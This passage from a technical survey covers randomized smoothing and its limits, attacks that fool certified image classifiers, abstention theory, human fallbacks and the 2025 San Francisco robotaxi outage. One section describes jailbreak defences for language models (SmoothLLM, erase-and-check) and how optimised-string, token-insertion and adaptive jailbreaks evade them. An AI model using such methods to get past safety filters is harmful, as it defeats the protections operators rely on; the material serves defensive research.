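Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require the noise to protect every possible base classifier whenever the most likely class's probability exceeds the second's by more than a set gap. The distribution of noisy copies must then stay almost the same after any permitted shift, or some base classifier could tell the shifted distribution from the original. They prove that the standard deviation of the noise must grow in proportion to √d for at least 99% of the values. They conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best a defender can do.

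The table applies these results to a 224 by 224 photograph with a vote of 75% to 25%, and shows how much noise would be needed to certify a change of 8 steps. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Noise | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 18 |
| Independent noise of any shape | At least 8.6 |
| Any noise at all | At least 0.6 |

Noise at the first two figures would completely obscure the photograph. The third is within the range that smoothed classifiers already use, so at this image size the theorem of Blum and colleagues does not rule out some cleverly correlated noise. The theorem does establish how fast the required noise grows with image size.

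#### Noise that varies with the input

Yang and colleagues allow the noise to depend on the input in any way, but they assume two classes and a certificate based only on the vote probability. They also require that, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier can still tell their noisy copies apart to a fixed degree. Without this minimum standard of accuracy, a defender could certify everything by adding enough noise to make all images look alike. Under these conditions, the ℓ∞ radius for a fairly close vote is at most a constant divided by √d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are at most a constant.

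The accuracy condition is fairly strict for the ℓ∞ norm, although they call it very mild. Two photographs that differ in a single colour value, fully dark in one and fully bright in the other, are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, yet a road-sign classifier need not distinguish them. Higher resolution alone does not reduce the possible ℓ∞ radius, because the possible ℓ2 radius grows in proportion to √d. The limits are therefore most serious when the additional values carry new information.

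Yang and colleagues mention two possible ways around their result. A defender could collect more information about the base classifier than the vote probability, though one such method took 100 times as long. The limit might also be weaker when there are many classes, but current certificates can't take advantage of this because they compare only the top two.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

If the number of dimensions is the problem, a defender can try to smooth fewer of them. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposes adding the noise in a low-dimensional space that leaves out features with little statistical importance, which an attacker could otherwise exploit.

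Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two smaller ones by taking alternate pixels. (The method that Sun and colleagues later gave a similar name is unrelated.) Each half has its own classifier and its own noise, and the system adds the two sets of class probabilities. If the leading class has probabilities p₁ and p₂ in the two halves, the certified radius is

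R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.25 and a probability of 0.9 in both halves, the radius is 0.45, compared with 0.32 for ordinary smoothing at p_A = 0.9. The attacker's changes to the two halves must have ℓ2 norms that add up to 0.64, and the total norm is smallest when each half changes by 0.32. Since the halves share no pixels, that total is √(0.32² + 0.32²), or 0.45.

The comparison assumes that a classifier can classify an image as reliably from half the pixels as from all of them. If the evidence is spread evenly over the image and the classifier adds it up, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.82 in each half, and the radius falls back to exactly 0.32. The method helps only if the probability falls by less than that. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

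They also present the method as a remedy for ℓ2 radii that shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The radii shrink this way only if the noise on each pixel shrinks as the image grows, as in their illustration, where σ = 1/√d. At a fixed σ, their upper limit on the radius does not fall with image size, and splitting the image in half raises that limit by a constant factor of about 1.4.

### Discarding noisy copies

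Most noisy copies look nothing like real photographs, so a system might discard the least plausible ones, or those the classifier labels with little confidence, and count votes among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the usual formula can then give a false certificate.

Suppose the system discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and labels 90% of the rest "stop" and 10% "speed limit". The smoothing theorem applies to shares of all the copies, because an attack also changes which copies pass the filter. Those shares are 9% for "stop" and 1% for "speed limit", so at σ = 0.25 the correct radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)), or 0.12. Using the 90% share of the remaining copies would give a radius of 0.32, which is too large.

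Khilji and colleagues tested a published confidence filter and found cases where the label changed inside the radius calculated from the surviving copies. The system can prevent this by including the discarded copies in the total, which requires no extra runs. The ordinary formula stays valid if the filter accepts a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted points is also accepted. For some other filters, a proven limit on how widely the surviving copies spread allows a larger radius than counting the discarded copies does. A denoiser avoids the problem because it repairs every copy instead of discarding some. These corrections make filtering safe but do not remove the dimension limit.

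### Shrinking classes

A smoothed classifier can also treat some classes much worse than others, even where all its certificates are valid. In the one-number example used earlier, the base classifier returned class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. Near the edges of B's region, more of the noisy copies fall outside it than inside, so the smoothed classifier returns A. With σ = 0.75, it returns B only between −0.47 and 0.47, and once σ exceeds 0.90, it never returns B.

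In many dimensions, a class region can disappear at much lower noise levels, because the total length of the noise is about σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions. A ball-shaped region of radius 10 in the space of CIFAR-10 images would disappear at a σ of about 0.18. Real class regions are not balls, but Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that certain regions that are open on one side also shrink.

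They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on noisy copies of the images. The last two columns give the average certified radius, first for correctly classified images only and then for all images, counting errors as zero.

| Noise level σ | Least accurate class | Most accurate class | Radius, correct images | Radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
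| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 1.40 | 0.38 |

At σ = 1.00, one network recognised 68% of ships but only 22% of cats. A developer who looked only at the radii of the correct answers would see steady improvement while the system was losing the ability to recognise some classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) also found that smoothed classifiers had high error rates for cats and dogs and low ones for cars and ships. Adversarial training produced a similar imbalance, so smoothing is not its only cause. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* describes the imbalance as a serious fairness problem that developers must solve before they can fully use smoothing in practice.

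Training on noisy copies reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks trained only on clean images, more than three-quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5. One CIFAR-10 class scored 98%, which suggests that the network was giving nearly every noisy image that label. But Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that noisy training can itself make one class expand and the other shrink, using an artificial dataset with a small group of outlying examples. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) proposes a training penalty aimed at the worst-performing class and gives what it describes as the first bound on that class's error for smoothed classifiers.

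### Large changes that look harmless

Brightening every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by 10 steps is hard to notice, but it has an ℓ2 norm of about 15. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploit the difference between what is small in the ℓ2 norm and what looks small to a person. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ that maximises

L(x + δ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · D(δ).

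L is high when the classifier confidently returns a wrong class on noisy copies of the altered image. C penalises a large overall shift in each colour, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. Each λ sets the strength of one penalty. The resulting change is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, like a faint shadow, with no limit on its ℓ2 norm.

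The attack averages over 400 noisy copies of the image, so it moves the copies as a group into the wrong class. The smoothed classifier then returns the wrong class with a certified radius. When the classifier did not abstain on the original image, the less restricted version of the attack always found an adversarial example, and a version that changed all three colours by the same amount succeeded 98.5% of the time.

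On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than the natural ones at all four noise levels tested (0.65 compared with 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for example). Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but on ImageNet the radii were about equal at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 1.0 the altered images averaged 0.64, compared with 1.04 for natural ones. A system that required a radius of 1.0 would have rejected most of these altered images, but also roughly half of the natural ones.

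These certificates are all mathematically correct. The answer is constant within the stated distance of the altered image, but the original image lies much further away. The certificate misleads only an operator who takes it as evidence that nobody has tampered with the image. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that certified defences in general can certify adversarial examples too, so a certificate cannot be used to distinguish them from clean inputs.

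### Language and vision-language models

Two runs of a chatbot rarely produce exactly the same text, so to apply smoothing, a defender has to turn each reply into something the system can count. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and others proposed in 2023, targets jailbreaks that depend on an optimised string of characters. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them, and judges whether each reply is a successful jailbreak. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority judgement. The guarantee assumes that the string stops working once a certain number of its characters change. This assumption may fail when an attacker rephrases a harmful request in ordinary language, because that attack doesn't depend on exact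 characters.

Erase-and-check, another 2023 method, deletes tokens from the prompt and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them, rather than taking a vote. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the system rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows quickly, reaching about 79 million for a 100-token prompt with up to five inserted tokens. Checking more versions also makes a false alarm on an innocent prompt more likely, and refusing innocent prompts makes the system less useful.

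Later researchers have tested defences for language models with adaptive attacks, which tend to succeed more often than the fixed attack strings used in early tests. Blocking fixed jailbreak strings is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, as is resisting fixed adversarial images.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) study models that take an image and a written prompt. They add Gaussian noise to the image and leave the prompt unchanged. A second model, which they call an oracle, sorts the replies into classes, which may be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's possible actions, or groups of replies with the same meaning. The system then takes a majority vote and calculates the usual ℓ2 radius.

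| Method | What the defender alters | How the system decides | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Random characters in the prompt | Majority of replies | A limit on the attack's success, if changing enough characters disables it |
| Erase-and-check | Tokens in the prompt, in every permitted combination | Rejects if the filter flags any version | Added tokens cannot hide a request that the filter would flag |
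| AdaptDel | Random tokens in the text | Majority of class labels | The same class within a number of edits |
| Vision-language smoothing | The image | Majority of replies, as sorted by the oracle | The same class of reply within an ℓ2 distance of the image |

The vision-language certificate doesn't cover changes to the prompt, which Seferis and colleagues leave to future work. To reduce the computation the method needs, they also analyse how the radius depends on the number of noisy copies, and conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough, with little loss.

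The oracle makes mistakes, and their theorem corrects for them. If it mislabels a fraction ε of replies, and q is the lower bound on the leading class's probability according to the oracle, then the bound on the true probability is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.94. The correction raises the bound because random errors in both directions move the vote towards one half, so a defender who knows only that ε is below one half can safely use q itself.

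This depends on the oracle being equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose instead that it mistakes 20% of harmful replies for harmless ones and never makes the opposite error. If 55% of the replies under noise are harmful, the oracle will label 44% harmful and 56% harmless. With enough copies, the system certifies "harmless" although most of the replies are harmful. The certificate is still valid for the model and oracle together, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but it guarantees only that the oracle's majority label will stay the same.

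## Whether the option to abstain makes robustness easier

When an attacker has altered an image, a classifier that may abstain only has to detect that the image is doubtful, rather than label it correctly. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue that this is often enough: a diagnostic model can request further tests, and a car that cannot identify an object can steer around it or come to a controlled stop. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computation, being able to abstain helps by at most about a factor of two in the size of the attack, which is less than many researchers have assumed.

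### When refusing costs less than answering

The usual rule for when to abstain goes back to Chow (1957). *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) states it for two classes, assigning a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and c to abstaining, where c is between 0 and one half. If the system's best guess is wrong with probability q, answering has an average loss of q and abstaining has a loss of c, so the system should abstain whenever q is greater than c. At c = 0.2, it should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

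The upper limit on c, the penalty for refusing, depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so refusing never improves on guessing when c is one half or more. With ten classes, the best guess can be wrong up to 90% of the time, so a higher c may still make sense. At c = 0, the system can refuse every input without penalty.

Vote shares do not give q directly, because a smoothed classifier can be wrong even when the vote is lopsided. An operator can use labelled images to measure how often answers with a given vote share are correct, but that measurement no longer holds once an attacker chooses the inputs.

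### Twice the distance

Tramèr therefore uses a worst-case definition. For an image x with correct label y, a system f succeeds at distance ε if

f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or "abstain" for every x̂ within ε of x.

The robust risk with detection is the share of images on which the system fails this test. The system may refuse altered images, but it must answer unaltered ones. Otherwise, a system that refused every image would count as perfectly robust.

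Certificates give a simple way to meet the definition. Suppose a smoothed classifier answers only when its certified radius is at least r, and it answers "stop" for a photograph x and "speed limit" for an altered version x̂. If the two photographs were less than 2r apart, their midpoint would be less than r from each. The certificate for x would then guarantee that the smoothed classifier returns "stop" at the midpoint, and the certificate for x̂ would guarantee that it returns "speed limit". It cannot return both, so the photographs must be at least 2r apart. An attacker who makes a smaller change can at most turn the answer into a refusal.

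Images with larger certified radii get more protection. If the system answers only when the certified radius is at least r, an attacker who wants a different answer for an image x must change it into an image x̂ that has that answer and a certified radius of at least r. If x has a certified radius R, the ball of radius R around x cannot overlap the ball of radius r around x̂, so the change must be at least R + r. For example, when the system requires a radius of 0.5, no change smaller than 1.3 can give an image with a radius of 0.8 a different answer.

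The table applies this to Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5.

| Size of the attack | Always answers: right answer guaranteed | Abstains below radius 0.5: no wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 29% |

The required radius extends the protection by 0.5 but reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs by 11 percentage points. The two systems also offer different kinds of guarantee. Under an attack of size 1.0, the system that always answers is certain to be right on 37% of the photographs. The abstaining system is certain not to give a wrong answer on 46%, but it is certain to answer on only 29%, because the attack can use up the rest of the radius.

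Because the votes are sampled, each submission of an altered image has up to an α chance of getting a false certificate, so repeated attempts weaken the guarantee.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's main theorem shows that no cleverer way of abstaining can gain much more. Start with any system that succeeds at distance ε on some share of images. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that always answers and is correct at distance ε/2 on at least the same share:

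1. Run the system on the received image x̂. If it answers, return that answer.
2. If it abstains, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ on which it does answer, and return that answer.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

If the attacker has moved the original x by at most ε/2, then x lies inside the search area. The system answers x, so the search always finds some x′ that the system answers. This x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance the system either abstains or answers correctly, so its answer on x′ is correct.

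The theorem has a counterpart in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender sends every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The construction is no use as a practical classifier because it would have to search too many images. For a CIFAR-10 image and a distance of 4 brightness steps, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, so the number of candidates can run to 2,932 digits. An attack such as PGD could look for a suitable image, but it might miss one that exists.

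Tramèr uses the conversion of a detector into a classifier as a test of plausibility. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector, but it needs a huge amount of computation when it runs. Nobody knows how to turn such computation into robustness, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the training images. Detector results that imply a record-breaking robust classifier therefore deserve as much suspicion as a direct claim to have built one.

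For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier was far better than any known at the time. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added them up:

failures ≤ false alarms + missed attacks + ordinary errors.

For a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and others published in 2021, this gives a failure rate of at most 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, or at least 56% success, at an ℓ2 distance of 4. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. On handwritten digits, the robustness claimed for the same detector extended to a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with an 8.

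Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them. The theorem does not prove that any particular claim is false, since a detector might contain an unnoticed breakthrough. It also doesn't cover patch attacks, because patch sizes don't add up the way distances do. Two small patches in opposite corners produce an image that no single small patch could.

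Tramèr proves the reverse direction with the midpoint argument. A classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2 can be made into an abstaining system that withstands attacks of size ε, but its accuracy on unaltered images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. How much this doubling helps depends on how quickly accuracy falls as attacks grow. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 85% accuracy under attacks of 2 brightness steps and 79% under attacks of 4, so ideal abstention would add 6 points at 4 steps. It would probably add more against larger attacks, where accuracy falls faster.

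### What a wider abstain region costs

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that widening the region in which a classifier abstains always raises its error on unaltered inputs and lowers its error under attack. They assume two classes and a fixed decision boundary, and count refusals as errors only on unaltered inputs. The wider region takes in some unaltered inputs that the classifier used to get right, which now count as errors, and some altered inputs that it used to get wrong, which no longer do.

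The earlier one-number example shows the size of the trade-off. The inputs come from bell curves centred on +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift an input by 0.5. The classifier abstains on any input within t of zero.

| t | Refused, no attack | Wrong, no attack | Refused or wrong, no attack | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
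| 0.25 | 12.1% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.0 | 47.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 6.7% |

Laidlaw and Feizi give a general formula for this kind of rule. Let F(t) be the share of inputs whose distance to the decision boundary is below t, counting the distance as negative if the classifier gets the input wrong. Ordinary error is F(t), and error under an attack of size ε is at most F(ε − t). If t is half of ε, both are at most F(ε/2), the error rate of an ordinary classifier under an attack of half the size. This is the same factor of two as before, and it explains why the two error rates match at t = 0.25.

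The theorem of Al Makdah and colleagues nearly follows from its definitions. It compares one abstain region with a larger region that contains it, so it does not rule out a training method that lowers both errors at once. The increase in ordinary error also consists entirely of refusals, and in the example, wrong answers on unaltered inputs fall as t rises.

### Training a network to abstain

A developer can apply the distance rule to a neural network by attacking every image the system receives. If the attack changes the answer within distance t, the system abstains. Laidlaw and Feizi used this as a baseline, but it is slow, and they proposed a faster method called Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL). The network gets an extra output class for "abstain", and training minimises

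−log p_y(x) + λ · [−log(p_y(x̃) + p_a(x̃))],

plus a term that discourages steep outputs. Here x̃ is an adversarial version of x, and p_y and p_a are the probabilities of the correct class and of abstaining. If the network gives x̃ a probability of 0.1 for "stop" and 0.8 for "abstain", the part in brackets is only 0.11. On the unaltered image, however, abstaining earns no credit. A larger λ puts more weight on safety under attack.

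An attack on a network that can abstain has to make it return a wrong class and keep it from abstaining. Laidlaw and Feizi built six attacks for this purpose. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps.

| System | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, never abstains | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
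| Adversarial training, abstains within 4 steps of the boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CARL, λ = ½ | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

With λ = 1, CARL refused as many unaltered images as the distance rule did, but misclassified far fewer of the rest. It looks worse under attack, but the comparison is uneven because CARL was tested against all six attacks and the distance rule only against PGD. The strongest single attack on this version of CARL succeeded on 30.1% of images, and the six together succeeded on 35.8%. Each attack therefore failed on some images where another succeeded, and the true figure may be higher.

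CARL passes Tramèr's plausibility test. Subtracting both error rates for λ = 1 leaves a success rate of at least 32% at 8 steps, which implies a classifier with 32% accuracy at 4 steps, below the 79% that ordinary classifiers had reached.

#### Charging for refusals under attack

CARL's training treats a refusal on an altered image as a complete success. Adversarial training with a rejection option (ATRO), the method of Kato and colleagues, assigns a refusal a loss of c. Its training searches for the altered image with the highest loss, whether from a wrong answer or a refusal, which matters if some attackers want the system to refuse.

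One experiment compared ATRO with a network that could also abstain but had no adversarial training, using a two-class task built from CIFAR-10 with c = 0.3. At a budget of 8 steps, ATRO had an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for the other network. Their refusal rates were similar, at 3.8% and 4.1%, so most of the improvement probably came from adversarial training. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained network without the option to abstain, which would have settled whether it did.

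Kato and colleagues also trained simpler classifiers on small tables of records. On one table, every method had an error rate of 55.3% under the strongest attack, and the classifiers that could abstain never did. A large enough change moves an input past the abstain region and into the region for another class.

#### Certified abstain classes

Sheikholeslami and others (2021) trained a network that has an abstain class and can be proved robust on individual images. Their method builds on interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible pixel values through the network, layer by layer, to bound each class score. The method certifies an image if, for every permitted change, either the correct class or the abstain class outscores all the wrong ones. Baharlouei and others later extended the approach to several abstain classes.

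Tramèr compares the 2021 results on CIFAR-10 with those of a certified classifier that always answers.

| Size of the attack | Certified, always answers | Certified, may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 39% | – |
| 8 steps | 33% | 37% |
| 16 steps | – | 32% |

At 8 steps, the option to abstain was associated with a gain of 4 percentage points. Each of the abstaining classifier's results is also within 2 points of the other classifier's result at half the distance, as the theorem would predict. Tramèr warns against reading too much into this match. With unlimited computation, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every image in the ball, so the theorem's inefficient constructions are less surprising here.

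### Counting uncertain votes

A smoothed classifier can also use the base classifier's doubts about individual noisy copies. In the method of Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, the base classifier returns "uncertain" for a copy when, for example, its two highest class probabilities are too close. The system counts "uncertain" as one more class in the vote. If p_U is its probability, p_A that of the leading class and p_B that of the strongest rival, the usual proof gives two radii:

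R_same = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(the larger of p_B and p_U))

R_safe = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Within R_same, the system keeps giving the same confident answer. Within R_safe, it may become uncertain, but it cannot switch to a different class.

At σ = 0.25, a sign that gets "stop" with probability 0.90 and "speed limit" with probability 0.10 has a certified radius of 0.32. The table shows what happens when some of those votes become "uncertain".

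| "Stop" | "Uncertain" | "Speed limit" | R_same | R_safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 89% | 6% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.41 |

In the last row, the doubt mainly affects the wrong votes, and even R_same increases. Däubener and colleagues found a few real images that behave this way for every model they tested, without retraining.

They set the threshold for "uncertain" so that the system lost at most 1% of its accuracy on a separate set of unaltered images. When they measured doubt by the gap between the top two probabilities, R_safe on CIFAR-10 was on average 11% to 21% larger than the ordinary radius, while R_same was 7% to 14% smaller. On ImageNet, R_safe was 7% to 13% larger.

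These gains have little effect on certified accuracy. For Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at radius 0.4, certified accuracy rose from 48.1% to 48.9% with a different measure, based on how evenly the probabilities are spread over all the classes. The strict limit on lost accuracy is probably one reason the effect is small. The midpoint rule gained 9 points at distance 1.0 on ImageNet but lost 11 points of ordinary accuracy.

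### How scoring changes the result

Whether abstention looks worthwhile depends on how a tester counts refusals. The table shows scores for four of the CIFAR-10 systems on unaltered images, where lower scores are better.

| System | Refusals count as errors | Refusals are free | Refusals cost 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| CARL, λ = ½ | 17.9 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 31.8 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
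| CARL, λ = 4 | 45.7 | 0.4 | 9.5 |

A different version of CARL does best under each scoring rule. The version with λ = 1 has the lowest overall penalty when the penalty for a refusal, c, is between about 0.09 and 0.47, so an operator needs only a rough estimate of c to choose among these systems.

A system can get a good (low) score while refusing most inputs. On a diabetes dataset, with a penalty of c = 0.2 for each refusal, ATRO refused 74% of the unaltered records and scored 0.174, compared with 0.279 for adversarial training without refusals. Kato and colleagues call these scores errors, but they appear to include the penalty for refusals, because on another of their datasets the score of 0.079 is almost exactly 0.2 times the refusal rate of 39.7%. A system that refused every diabetes record would have scored 0.200, nearly as good as ATRO. When c was 0.4, ATRO refused nothing and scored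 0.279, the same as adversarial training without refusals.

Some error rates cover only the inputs that a system answers, which can hide what has changed. Kato and colleagues also added adversarial training to SelectiveNet, an existing network that learns when to abstain. Under 8-step attacks on CIFAR-10, the original network had an error rate of 67.7% and a refusal rate of 49.3%. These add up to 117%, so the error rate must exclude refused images. With adversarial training, the rates fell to 46.8% and 28.3%. As shares of all images, wrong answers stayed at about 34% while correct answers rose from 16% to 38%, so adversarial training mostly replaced refusals with correct answers.

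When a system answers more of its close votes, accuracy that counts abstentions as errors can rise even if the new answers are no better than guesses. *Robust Privacy* smooths a classifier that sorts medical insurance records into two risk classes. At σ = 1.0, increasing the number of noisy copies from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced the abstention rate from 8.1% to 3.6% and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.2%. If that accuracy figure counts abstentions as errors, only about half of the newly answered records got the right label, no better than random guessing between two classes. With a penalty of 1 for an error and c = 0.2 for an abstention, answering those records would raise their average penalty from 0.2 to about 0.5.

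A refusal can also leak information. *Robust Privacy* uses smoothing to stop an observer from working out details such as a patient's age from the label. An observer who sees a refusal learns that the vote was close, so the record probably lies near the boundary between the two classes. Always returning a label would hide this, but the patients with the closest votes would get little more than a guess.

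## When a deployed system has to answer

In those comparisons, every refusal carried the same penalty. In a working system, the harm from a refusal depends on what happens next. A car whose sign reader abstains is still moving, and a patient whose scan gets no result still needs treatment or a discharge. If nobody has planned a response, the car keeps its speed and the scan waits in a queue. Refusing therefore means using the fallback, which helps only if the fallback does better than the model would have on the same input.

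### Two kinds of fallback

Lorenz and colleagues sort fallbacks by what they sacrifice. Some, such as a simpler model, a set of hand-written rules or a constant answer, always produce an output, though usually a worse one. An attacker cannot change a constant answer, but it has little or no value. Others preserve the quality of the answers but withhold or delay them, or use more resources. For example, a login system may refuse access, or a person may take over.

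For the first kind, the average usefulness of the whole system is

u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback,

where a is the abstention rate. If the model is right on 95% of inputs and a rule-based backup on 70%, the system is right on 94.8% at an abstention rate of 1% and on 92% at a rate of 12%.

For the second kind, the average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

The model runs first on every input, so c_model is always part of the total. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model takes 10 milliseconds and a person takes 10 seconds, the average time per input is 110 milliseconds at an abstention rate of 1% and 1,210 milliseconds at 12%. Even at 1%, people account for over 90% of the total time.

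Lorenz and colleagues assume that the fallback is much less useful than the model, so u_total falls as a rises. If the fallback is a specialist who outperforms the model, u_total rises with a. Both formulas give averages, which don't measure how long an input waits.

### A review team sized for 1%

An app store that screens new software for malware might send every file it can't classify confidently to a human reviewer. Lorenz and colleagues give this example but no measurements. Suppose the store receives 100,000 files a day and each review takes five minutes. A reviewer working eight hours could then check 96 files a day.

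| | 1% abstention | 12% abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Files for review per day | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Hours of review per day | 83 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 11 | 125 |
| Files left over each day with 11 reviewers | 0 | 10,944 |

After five days at a 12% abstention rate, the 11 reviewers would be 54,720 files behind. If the rate then returned to 1%, they could clear only 56 old files a day, and the backlog would last more than two and a half years. The store would have to hire more people, approve files unread or stop accepting updates.

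Queues form even when a team has enough capacity on average. If files reach a single reviewer at random and review times vary at random, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With five-minute reviews, the average wait is 5 minutes at ρ = 0.5 and 45 minutes at ρ = 0.9. Abstentions can also arrive in clusters. If the classifier is unsure about one popular software library, every app that includes it may need a review in the same week.

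Network intrusion detection is too fast for this arrangement. In the traffic study described earlier, the best abstention rates on one dataset were 3% and 12%, depending on the model. On a network with 1,000 new connections a second, even 3% is 30 doubtful connections a second, so the fallback has to be automatic. It must either let the connection through, which gives an intruder a way in, or block it, which cuts off legitimate users.

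### Robotaxis in a power cut

A driver is an obvious fallback for a road-sign reader, but a distracted driver might need five seconds to take over. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 70 metres in that time. A driverless taxi has to stop or call for help instead.

Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee and wait for the reply before crossing. These requests create work for a fallback, as a smoothed classifier's abstentions do, though they are not abstentions of that kind.

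On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation, which led to a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for replies.

In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said the trouble began at about 5 pm, although some lights had failed by noon. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that, under the regulator's definition, they could not end without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other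 causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that Waymo told a city hearing about 70 people were on duty at any time to help its entire fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or roughly 36 per helper. That ratio may work well on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times. But if one in twelve of the 829 cars had requested help at once, they would have occupied almost the whole team.

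Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests. In either case, a car that waits for a reply needs a fallback if none comes. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring a connection.

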